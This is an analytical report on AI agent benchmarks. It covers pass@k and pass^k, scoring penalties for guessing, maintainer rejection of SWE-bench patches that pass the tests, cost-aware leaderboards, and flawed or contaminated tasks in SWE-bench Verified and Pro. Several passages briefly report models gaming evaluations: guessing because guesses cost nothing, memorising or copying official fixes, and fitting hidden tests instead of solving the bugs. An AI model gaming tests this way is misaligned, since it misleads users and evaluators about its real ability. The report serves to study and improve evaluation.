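With 6 successes in 10 attempts and k = 3, there are 120 possible groups of three. Four of them contain only failures and 20 contain only successes, which gives a pass@3 of 96.7% and a pass^3 of 16.7%. Putting the observed rate of 0.6 into the earlier formulas instead gives 93.6% and 21.6%. On average, this shortcut underestimates pass@k and overestimates pass^k.

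The two metrics reward different improvements. Each change in the table below raises the chance of success on one task by 10 percentage points, so both changes raise the average over single attempts by the same amount.

| Change in the chance of success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| from 5% to 15% | from 34% to 73% | stays near 0% |
| from 85% to 95% | stays near 100% | from 27% to 66% |

A developer aiming for a high pass@k should therefore work on tasks that the agent almost never solves, and make its attempts as varied as possible. This makes sense when something can pick out the successful attempt, such as a project's own tests or a proof checker. Without such a check, a user who gets eight patches doesn't know which one works. Retries also cost money, which neither metric counts. A developer aiming for a high pass^k should make the agent more reliable on tasks it usually solves,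 for example by adding checks to the scaffold or replacing an unreliable step with ordinary code. That suits customer service, where an agent handles the same kind of request thousands of times and each customer sees only one attempt.

*tau-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k and tests agents on simulated conversations with airline and shop customers. According to *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (Creadore and Woakz, 2026), the benchmark compares the state of a database after the conversation with the state the task called for. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded in more than 60% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Its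 definition of reliability covers consistency between runs, how well an agent copes with changes to its input, how predictable its failures are and how much harm they do.

These results are what one would expect if developers had mostly worked on average accuracy, but they don't show that the metric was the cause. Consistency may be harder to improve than average accuracy. Neither paper studied how developers respond to metrics, so it is also unclear whether teams that report pass^k build their agents differently.

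Software teams often define success differently, as not breaking anything that used to work. Creadore and Woakz audited the tests for the tools that an AI product called Praxa offers its model. Of 139 cases, 27 failed, yet the check that developers must pass reported no failures, because it exempts known problems. The exemption is reasonable for catching new faults, but a developer who only wants to pass the check has no reason to fix those 27.

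### When guessing costs nothing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero otherwise, so an agent that admits it does not know scores the same as one that answers wrongly. A guess with a 1% chance of being right scores 0.01 points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Search-R1's training reward and SWE-bench's score work the same way.

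Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and penalising mistakes accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5 a mistake costs 1 point, with t = 0.75 it costs 3, and with t = 0.9 it costs 9.

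Penalising wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A answers all of 100 questions and gets 70 right, while agent B answers 65, gets 62 right and abstains on the other 35. Under ordinary accuracy, A leads by 70 to 62. Now suppose each wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold, and abstentions score zero. With t = 0.75, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so A scores 70 − 30 × 3 = −20 and B scores 62 − 3 × 3 = 53. B scores higher than A for any threshold above about 23%.

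Teaching an agent to recognise its own uncertainty can only lower its score under ordinary accuracy, but the penalty rule rewards it, along with scaffolds that hand doubtful cases to a person. The rule is harder to apply to agents than to question answering, because an agent may have changed files or sent messages before it realises that it should stop, and because some mistakes do more harm than others. Deleting a customer's booking is worse than failing to find a cheaper one, so a single threshold for a whole benchmark would be crude. Designers would also have to choose the threshold in advance, since developers could otherwise pick whichever one put their own agent first.

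### What maintainers think of patches that pass

All of these metrics depend on a grader, which may not check qualities that users care about. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measured how much this matters for software repair. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, covering 95 tasks. 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

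Maintainers' reviews are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years earlier. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score (standard error 2.7 points). Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

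Some rejections were about style or a project's conventions, which tests don't measure. But maintainers also rejected patches that broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, which the tests are supposed to catch. The tests rarely failed valid patches. The patches that failed covered 27 tasks, and maintainers found a valid fix for only one of those tasks.

The study compares benchmark results with expert judgement on the same patches, so it is strong evidence that passing the tests is not the same as being acceptable. It is weaker evidence about what agents are capable of, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the old human patches. The newest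 model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may be different for current agents.

There is only weak evidence that the gap between benchmark scores and maintainer acceptance is growing. METR estimates that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores (standard error 5.5). The difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) among models that were the best available at release.

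These results are consistent with the survey's concern about code that passes tests but is hard to maintain, but they don't show that optimising for tests made the code worse. One comparison even suggests otherwise, since most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which SWE-bench does not reward. GPT-5 did considerably worse on quality than the Anthropic models, although about as many of its patches passed the tests. To find out whether training on tests lowers quality, researchers would need to have maintainers review patches from two versions of one model, one trained with test results as the reward and one without.

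## What changes when cost is counted

Extra attempts raise an agent's pass@k, but each one costs money. On a leaderboard that reports only accuracy, a developer can therefore rise by spending more on every task, without improving the model or the method.

### What retries buy

Suppose an agent has a 0.7 chance of solving a task on each try, the tries are independent, and a reliable check shows when it has succeeded. The agent stops at the first success and gives up after five failures. Then

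chance of success = 1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 99.8%, and

average number of tries = 1 + 0.3 + 0.3² + 0.3³ + 0.3⁴ ≈ 1.43.

Retrying raises accuracy by 30 points and costs 43% more, which many users would pay. But this is a problem for research, because another team could reach 95% with an elaborate planning method and get credit for it even though it works less well than retrying.

Retries cost more on harder tasks because an agent needs more of them to succeed. If an agent has a 5% chance of success on each try, a limit of five tries gives it a 23% chance of solving the task and uses 4.5 tries on average. A limit of fifty raises the chance to 92% and the average to 18.5 tries. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from near zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. They see no obvious point at which more computation stops raising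 scores, though AlphaCode needed a thousand times as many retries to go from over 15% to over 30%.

### The HumanEval experiment

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues tested how much of the progress on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, came from extra attempts. In the version they used, each problem comes with example tests. They reran three published agents that respond when their code fails these tests. LDB debugs the code, LATS explores alternative solutions, and Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again.

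They compared these agents with three much simpler ones. "Retry" calls GPT-4 up to five times until the example tests pass. "Warming" does the same but makes the model's output more random on later tries. "Escalation" starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
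| GPT-3.5, one call | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LDB (GPT-4, with GPT-3.5 as debugger) | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-4 throughout) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored 5 points lower. Neither LATS nor Reflexion beat a single call to GPT-4. The best version of LDB matched warming's score at 2.6 times the cost. Kapoor and colleagues also tested older versions of the models, in case the newer ones had seen the problems in training, and found a similar pattern.

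The paper says that LDB costs over 50% more than warming, but the version with GPT-3.5 as debugger cost slightly less than warming. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports a 50-fold saving over all three agents, but that figure applies only to LATS.

Many researchers had credited planning, reflection and debugging for the high scores on HumanEval, according to Kapoor and colleagues, who knew of no paper that had compared such an agent with retry, warming or escalation on this benchmark. Without that comparison, nobody could tell whether the scores came from a better method or from more attempts. Their experiment doesn't show that reflection is useless, because GPT-4 alone solved about 90% of the problems, which left little room for improvement. They suggested that these techniques might help on harder tasks such as SWE-bench.

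### Results on harder tasks

Later results are mixed. SciCode tests whether agents can implement scientific algorithms. On Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, o4-mini without tools scores 9.2% on this benchmark for $1.74, and o3 with tools gets the same score for $111.11. The two agents differ in both model and tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

Specialised agents did better in Ai2's *AstaBench* (2025), which covers more than 2,400 problems in scientific research. Ai2, a non-profit institute, built an agent called Asta v0 that passes each problem to one of five specialised helpers. It scored 53.0%, and the next best agent, GPT-5 in a simple loop of reasoning and acting called ReAct, scored 43.3%. But on questions about the scientific literature, several commercial research agents failed to beat a ReAct agent with a good model and a large collection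 of papers to search.

Debugging also seems to matter more on long tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that rerun the code behind published papers. Agents that found the cause of an error and fixed it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that abandoned the original code and wrote their own. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents tried both approaches. Agents may rewrite the code only when the fix is hard, so this evidence is weaker than a randomized experiment would give.

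None of these comparisons gave the simpler agent the same budget to spend on retries. Retrying would also be harder to use on SWE-bench than on HumanEval, because it depends on having a way to check each attempt. HumanEval supplies example tests, but an agent working on SWE-bench doesn't see the tests that will grade it.

### The Pareto frontier

One agent dominates another if it is better on either accuracy or cost and no worse on the other. The agents that no other agent dominates form the Pareto frontier. On HumanEval, warming dominates retry, Reflexion and LATS. LDB with GPT-4 throughout is on the frontier because its average accuracy is 0.1 points higher than warming's, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs.

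A developer can also mix two agents by assigning tasks to them at random. Sending 76% of the HumanEval problems to warming and 24% to escalation would cost $1.93, the same as one GPT-4 call per problem, and would solve 91.2% on average, compared with GPT-4's 89.6%. For this reason Kapoor and colleagues draw the frontier as a convex curve, which leaves out the single GPT-4 call even though no other agent in the table dominates it. Mixing agents makes sense for a company that runs thousands of tasks and cares about the average, but less so if every customer expects the same quality.

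Ranking agents by accuracy divided by cost would make GPT-3.5 the best agent in the table, with almost 1,500 points per dollar against 38 for warming. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that such a ratio can favour an agent too inaccurate to use, and recommends setting a minimum accuracy and a maximum cost, then choosing from the frontier. It also counts failed calls, timeouts and abandoned attempts as part of an agent's cost. The guide acknowledges that its support for selecting on accuracy and cost together comes from a single re-evaluation study.

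### Spending once to save on every run

Developers can also optimise an agent for accuracy and cost together. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish the fixed cost of tuning an agent, which a developer pays once, from the variable cost of running it. Spending more on tuning can make each run cheaper.

Kapoor and colleagues tried this on HotPotQA, whose questions require information from more than one document. DSPy, a framework that tunes prompts automatically, adds up to eight worked examples to the prompt, and the user pays for the model to process them on every call. Kapoor and colleagues instead searched for ways to raise accuracy and shorten the prompt at the same time, varying the number and choice of examples, the formatting instructions and the randomness of the model's output. They measured accuracy as the share of 200 test questions for which the agent retrieved every document it needed,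 regardless of its final answer.

| Model | Tuning method | Accuracy | Variable cost per 100 questions | Fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | DSPy, few-shot | 47.0% | $0.384 | $0.03 |
| GPT-3.5 | DSPy, random search | 49.5% | $0.376 | $2.70 |
| GPT-3.5 | Joint optimisation | 50.9% | $0.174 | $2.71 |
| Llama-3-70B | DSPy, few-shot | 62.2% | $0.661 | $0.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | DSPy, random search | 61.7% | $0.643 | $4.82 |
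| Llama-3-70B | Joint optimisation | 60.1% | $0.374 | $3.84 |

Kapoor and colleagues report that joint optimisation cut variable cost by 53% for GPT-3.5 and 41% for Llama-3-70B, with similar accuracy. Llama's accuracy fell by about 2 points, or three to four questions out of 200.

If F is the fixed cost and v the variable cost per question, joint optimisation pays for itself after

n = (F_joint − F_default) / (v_default − v_joint)

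questions. Kapoor and colleagues put this at 1,275 for GPT-3.5 and 1,332 for Llama. Those figures match a comparison with the few-shot method, which costs almost nothing to tune. Random search costs about as much to tune as joint optimisation, so against that method the break-even point comes after about nine questions for GPT-3.5 and immediately for Llama.

A newer system, *Agentic AutoRAG* (2026), improved both accuracy and cost. It uses a language-model agent to design pipelines that retrieve documents and answer questions about them. On healthcare documents, its median pipeline reached 77% accuracy at $0.00074 per question, while the best pipeline from a standard statistical search reached 71.5% at $0.00128. But the system had generated the exam itself, and the statistical search did better among the cheapest pipelines, where both methods scored below 60%.

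A leaderboard that counts only the cost of each run leaves out the cost of training and tuning. It would reward a team for spending heavily on training a small model to replace a large one, and it would not show that Search-R1 took 33 times as long to train as s3. It would also leave out engineering time, and Ai2 says that Asta v0's lead required significantly more development work.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

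Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, extended this kind of accounting to nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Their evaluation harness, HAL, accepts any agent that can be called through a simple Python function. It runs attempts in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines and records each model call with its token count and cost. They made 21,730 attempts with nine models, also varying the scaffold and benchmark, for about $40,000.

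More expensive agents were often no more accurate. The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.1, was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven. On average, less than a third of the models were on the frontier. That share would be larger if the frontier included every agent that no other agent dominates, rather than only those on the convex curve. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, an agent with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while one with GPT-5 cost $171 and scored 42%. The agents also used different scaffolds, so the nine-fold difference in cost can't be attributed to the models alone.

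An agent can be on the frontier without being useful. HAL's frontier starts from a point at zero cost and zero accuracy, which represents using no agent, so the first agent on it is the one with the most accuracy per dollar. On HAL's page for *CORE-Bench Hard*, a test of reproducing published research, one agent is listed as Pareto optimal with 8.9% accuracy because it cost only $2.05.

Some of these findings are out of date or need correcting. CORE-Bench Hard was the one benchmark where Opus 4.1 reached the frontier, with 51.1% for $412. Princeton University now lists Opus 4.5 with a newer scaffold at 77.8% for $87, or 95.5% after manual corrections to the grading, so Opus 4.1 is no longer on the frontier there either. According to the HAL paper's abstract, more reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most runs. However, the results section reports that accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of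 36 comparisons, which does not establish that accuracy fell in most of them.

The dollar figures are also less exact than they look. *CORE-Bench Hard* notes that they exclude the discounts providers give for text a model has recently processed. Most entries come from a single run, and costs can vary as much as scores do. One DeepSeek R1 agent ran the benchmark twice, costing about $35 in one run and $128 in the other. The leaderboard has grown to 26,597 attempts, but its operators have paused adding new models while they study reliability, so it offers little information about the models of late 2026.

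Cost can still distinguish agents when accuracy no longer does. Nadgir and colleagues corrected the errors they found in CORE-Bench Hard and tested 20 agents on the resulting 39 tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, at its high reasoning setting, both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. At that score, a developer could gain at most one more task but would still have plenty of room to reduce cost.

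### Limits on time

Some benchmarks limit time instead of money. According to Hugging Face, MLE-Bench gives an agent 24 hours on one graphics processor for each of 75 machine-learning competitions. RE-Bench gives agents and human experts the same eight hours on each of seven research problems. ResearchGym limits both, allowing $10 of model calls and 12 to 24 hours on one processor for each task.

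A time limit favours fast models and agents that work on several things at once. It doesn't discourage waste, because ten copies of an agent working in parallel finish as quickly as one but cost ten times as much. It can also turn correct work into a failure. Of the 56 failures that Nadgir and colleagues examined, 17 were timeouts. In 14 of these, the agent had used its time on repeated fixes that didn't work, and extra time might not have helped. But in one run, Opus 4.6 had computed the right value, and the 45-minute limit expired before the harness collected its answer.

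The choice between time and money also changes which agents look efficient. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) draws a separate frontier for each. OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research is only on the cost frontier, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is only on the time frontier. HAL does not report time because it runs so many attempts in parallel that problems such as hitting a provider's rate limit could add variation to the measured times and make them unrepresentative of normal use.

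### How leaderboards report cost in 2026

Several leaderboards now put a price next to each score. Arena reports the price per task for agents and shows the Pareto frontier. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* gives the average success rate and average cost per task for each agent-model pair across six benchmarks. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, which tests whether code stays clean as an agent extends it, reports dollars per checkpoint, such as $3.84 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Hugging Face wrote in April 2026 that most leaderboards still did not rank accuracy against cost.

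The argument for counting cost has influenced at least some benchmark designers. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) records the cost of each task and cites *AI Agents That Matter* as the reason. This is evidence of a change in what researchers report. Finding out whether that change leads developers to build cheaper agents would require comparing their work before and after a leaderboard added a cost column.

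Averaging costs over different tasks also involves a choice. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) tests agents on games whose costs per turn differ by orders of magnitude, so a simple average would mostly reflect the most expensive game. It divides a model's cost in each game by the average cost for that game, then takes the geometric mean of these ratios. For G games,

relative cost index = (ρ_1 × ρ_2 × … × ρ_G)^(1/G),

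where ρ_g is the ratio for game g. An index of 2 means roughly twice the average cost. In an invented example with two models and two games, this reverses the order:

| Model | Cost in long game | Cost in short game | Simple average | Relative cost index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10.00 | $0.10 | $5.05 | 0.67 |
| B | $8.00 | $0.40 | $4.20 | 1.19 |

Someone who plays both games equally often will pay less with B. The index is more useful to someone whose mix of tasks differs from the benchmark's, because it keeps one expensive game from deciding the result. A developer trying to improve the simple average would work almost entirely on the long game, but halving the cost of either game would improve the index equally.

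### Dollars, tokens or computation

A benchmark can count cost in dollars or tokens, and both have problems. Prices change quickly. The price of o3 fell by 80% after its release, and a cut that large can move an agent onto the frontier without any change to the agent. Token counts don't depend on prices, but they treat all tokens as equal, even though an input token for Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much as one for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the HAL paper, Kapoor and colleagues found Opus 4.1 on the token frontier for three of eight benchmarks but on the dollar frontier for only one.

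The price of a token can also mislead, because a weaker model may need many more of them. In Ai2's tests, o3 cost 6 to 10 times as much per token as Gemini Flash. But the Gemini agent took more steps and sometimes got stuck in loops, so it cost four times as much per problem and scored half as well. (These figures date from August 2025. A later change to the instructions roughly doubled the costs on two of the search benchmarks, but Ai2 says that its main conclusions still hold.)

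The number of parameters a model uses is an even less reliable guide to price. Mistral, a model developer, used this number in 2024 to present its models as efficient. By that measure, Mixtral 8x7B cost about the same to run as Llama 2 13B, but Kapoor and colleagues found that one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

The best solution is probably to publish token counts and calculate prices from them, as Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024. HAL lets visitors enter their own prices. AstaBench applies one price list to all submissions, so a price cut doesn't favour whoever ran their agent last. A buyer still needs to know current prices and how much of the text qualifies for a discount.

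### Testing a model or choosing a product

Kapoor and colleagues don't think every benchmark should report dollar costs. A researcher testing whether a new architecture works needs measurements that stay the same over time, and may prefer to hold training computation constant. A company choosing a product cares about what it will cost. A benchmark that works well for the researcher can therefore mislead the company.

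One example is NovelQA, which asks about 2,300 questions on 88 novels. One approach puts the whole novel into the model's prompt, while another retrieves a few relevant passages for each question. With GPT-4, both scored about 68% in a single run each. NovelQA asks all the questions about a novel at once, so the first approach has to process each book only once. A reader would normally ask questions one at a time, which could mean processing the whole book again for each question.

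| How the questions arrive | Whole novel in the prompt | Retrieved passages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, for the whole benchmark | $99.80 | $52.80 | 1.9 |
| First question about a novel | $1.115 | $0.051 | 22 |
| Each later question about that novel | $1.115 | $0.022 | 50 |

Adding a cost column to NovelQA would not have fixed this, because the costs would apply to a situation that rarely occurs. A developer building a chatbot for readers would see a two-fold difference when the real one was at least 20-fold. These figures use May 2024 prices. Discounts for text a model has already processed would now narrow the gap for later questions.

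### Expensive ideas that may become cheap

The main objection to counting cost is that it may discourage ideas that are expensive now but would become affordable. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, an agent that costs $134.50 would cost less than $2 after two years.

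When model prices fall, simple agents get cheaper too. If the price of GPT-4 fell by 90%, LATS would cost $13.45 on HumanEval and the simpler warming method about $0.25, so warming would still be 55 times cheaper. The comparison would change only if LATS became more efficient or worked better with newer models or on harder tasks. A more expensive agent that scores no higher would struggle to attract attention even on a leaderboard that ignored cost.

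The objection is stronger against a fixed spending limit than against a frontier, which still includes the most accurate agent, however expensive. A cap of $4 per task excludes any method that needs $10, even if it is the only one that works. Kapoor and colleagues argue that researchers should control for cost even if they care only about new ideas, because otherwise gains from retries can be mistaken for gains from a new idea. This control requires giving a new method and a simple one the same budget, which can be large.

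There is little evidence on how often cost limits have led researchers to abandon a good idea, but Cottier's figures suggest a reason to keep some evaluations expensive. If an ability that costs thousands of dollars to demonstrate today will cost a few dollars in a year or two, a benchmark with a low spending limit will miss it until it is cheap enough for many people to use.

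## Which tasks are tested and which are held back

Benchmark designers choose the tasks and decide whether developers can see them in advance. Most agent benchmarks have a few hundred tasks, and often all of them are public. Developers can then raise their scores by preparing for those particular tasks, which may be easier than building a better agent.

### Why small public task sets reward shortcuts

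HumanEval has only 164 problems, so each is worth about 0.6 percentage points. A developer who reads the logs of failed runs can write a rule for each common failure, and a handful of rules may add several points. Some task sets are also lopsided. Willison counted the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by project and found that 231 of the 500 come from Django and another 75 from SymPy, a mathematics library. A scaffold that includes instructions for running Django's tests could therefore do better on 46% of the benchmark, but those instructions would not help with most other software.

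Kapoor and colleagues consider this a more serious problem for agents than contamination, the presence of test problems or solutions in a model's training data. A model may not reproduce a solution from its training data, but a developer can write the solution directly into a scaffold. In principle, a table listing the answer to every task would score 100% on many agent benchmarks. Anyone who looked at the code would notice such a table, but a prompt whose advice happens to suit the test tasks is much harder to spot, and the developer may have written it without meaning to cheat.

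The standard protection in machine learning is a holdout, test material that developers never see. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the holdout should differ from the public tasks. They distinguish four levels of generality and checked 17 agent benchmarks against these levels in 2024.

| Level | What the benchmark is meant to measure | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
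|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | one task under fixed conditions, such as US grade-school maths problems | more examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | one task under changing conditions, such as booking flights on a site that may change its layout | examples that differ from the public ones | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | any task in one domain, such as web browsing | whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
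| General-purpose | tasks in many domains | whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Only 5 of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable holdout, and 7 had no holdout and no stated plan to add one. The count is generous because it includes benchmarks whose designers had only said they planned to create a holdout. It also involves some guesswork, because many designers had not said how general their benchmark was meant to be, and Kapoor and colleagues had to infer this from how each paper presented its benchmark.

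By this standard, an agent that can program only in Python is acceptable if the benchmark tests only Python. Kapoor and colleagues hold benchmark designers responsible for preventing shortcuts, because designing one test without shortcuts is easier than checking every agent for them.

### STeP on WebArena

WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of six websites, including Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab. In mid-2024 an agent called STeP led its leaderboard with a score of 35.8%. That was over 10 percentage points ahead of the next agent and more than double the best result in the original WebArena paper.

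STeP's developers wrote policies, or short procedures, for the kinds of tasks in the benchmark. Several of the Reddit tasks, for example, require opening a user's profile. STeP's policy for this adds "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. This works until the site changes its address format, which the copies in WebArena never do. An agent may call dozens of policies during one task. If it makes 30 calls and each has a 1% chance of failing after a redesign, the chance that all of them work is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%.

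This approach is reasonable given the developers' aim, which was to show how an agent can combine prepared policies to carry out tasks known in advance. A company that automates the same twenty web forms every day has such tasks. But someone choosing an agent for unfamiliar websites could easily misread the 35.8%. Kapoor and colleagues expect STeP to score far lower on new sites, though they did not test this.

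STeP's policies match the benchmark's tasks, which is unusually direct evidence that a task set can influence what developers build. A second leaderboard with hidden websites would have let the same developers compete on known tasks without suggesting that their agent could handle new ones.

### SWE-bench Verified from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair. In one, a user reports that a function in the scikit-learn library ignores a setting called `copy`. To pass the tests, a patch must produce a warning with the exact wording that project members chose in a discussion the agent cannot see.

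OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened SWE-bench tasks for flaws. OpenAI discarded a task if any of its three reviewers reported a serious flaw, which removed 68.3% of the 1,699 candidates. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the 500 tasks OpenAI kept. Agents also scored higher on the kept tasks than on original tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

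The screening also changed which skills the benchmark rewarded. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 tasks would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, and only 45 would take more than an hour. The screening removed vague bug reports, so an agent gained little from being good at working out what a user meant.

The new benchmark quickly became a standard figure in model announcements. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic listed it among their headline numbers, and cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

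It took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. In one task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A correct fix that uses another name fails.
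- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the task did not ask for. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose from those a strong model had trouble with. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. The audit would also have missed most tests that are too lenient, since models tend to pass those. METR's maintainers, by contrast, rarely found that the tests had rejected a valid patch, but they reviewed few rejected patches.

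If those 82 tasks can't be solved without inside knowledge, an agent lacking it could score at most 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 later scored 96.0%. Assuming that score covers all 500 tasks, the model failed only 20, so it must have passed at least 62 of the flawed ones. It may have followed the projects' conventions, guessed well or remembered the official solutions. At this level, a developer has little to gain from making an agent better at fixing bugs, and more from helping it predict what the hidden tests expect.

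### Evidence that models remembered the solutions

OpenAI foresaw contamination in 2024 because the tasks came from public code that AI companies use for training. It later noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not clearly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

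OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out what they had memorized. Each model reproduced the official fix or details of the description for some tasks. Given only the ID of the username-validator task from Django, Gemini produced the official fix, including the change from `$` to `\Z` in both places.

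This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much their scores benefited. OpenAI writes that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but gives no figure. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They found a performance gap of 32% to 62.5% between the problems most and least similar to training data. Memorization probably explains only part of this gap, because common types of problem may also be easier.

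After the audit, OpenAI advised other companies to use SWE-bench Pro instead.

### What happened to SWE-bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro*, a paper from the data company Scale AI, describes a benchmark of 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The fixes change an average of 107 lines in four files. Scale made 731 tasks public and keeps 858 for its own use. The other 276 come from start-ups' private code, and Scale publishes scores on them but not the tasks.

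The public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Scale expected this to deter companies from training on the tasks, but a licence does not prevent them from doing so.

*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that developers were moving to the new benchmark and that the center's own dashboard was switching too. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's advice, audited 100 random tasks with help from Claude and found that many were flawed. The most common flaw was that the tests barely checked the feature. One task is to add a way to register with an invitation and no email address, yet both of its tests supply an email address. In another task, the original programmers had mistakenly made "is not one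 of" behave like "is one of". The tests contain the same mistake, so an agent that writes the correct behavior fails.

Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, also audited the grading. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, it found wrong verdicts in about a third of the attempts it reviewed.

OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

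Each of these audits has weaknesses. The LessWrong audit relied partly on a model's judgement, Datacurve has a rival product to promote, and OpenAI's own models compete on the benchmark. OpenAI also fully reviewed only the flagged tasks, so it could have missed flaws in the rest. But all three found many broken tasks, and they found errors in both directions, so it is hard to say whether SWE-bench Pro's scores are too high or too low.

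The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of this increase probably came from looser test conditions. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at launch, but Scale Labs now lists it at 41.8%, with no cost limit and up to 250 steps.

SWE-bench Pro was still in wide use in September 2026. *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by the software vendor Morph, lists 89.9%, by Claude Opus 5.5, as the highest company-reported score. If that score covers the whole public set, the model failed only 74 tasks, so it passed at least 126 of the 200 that OpenAI's more cautious review called broken. Some of these have lenient tests, but passing the others may have required memorized fixes or luck. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying fixes from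 the projects' histories.

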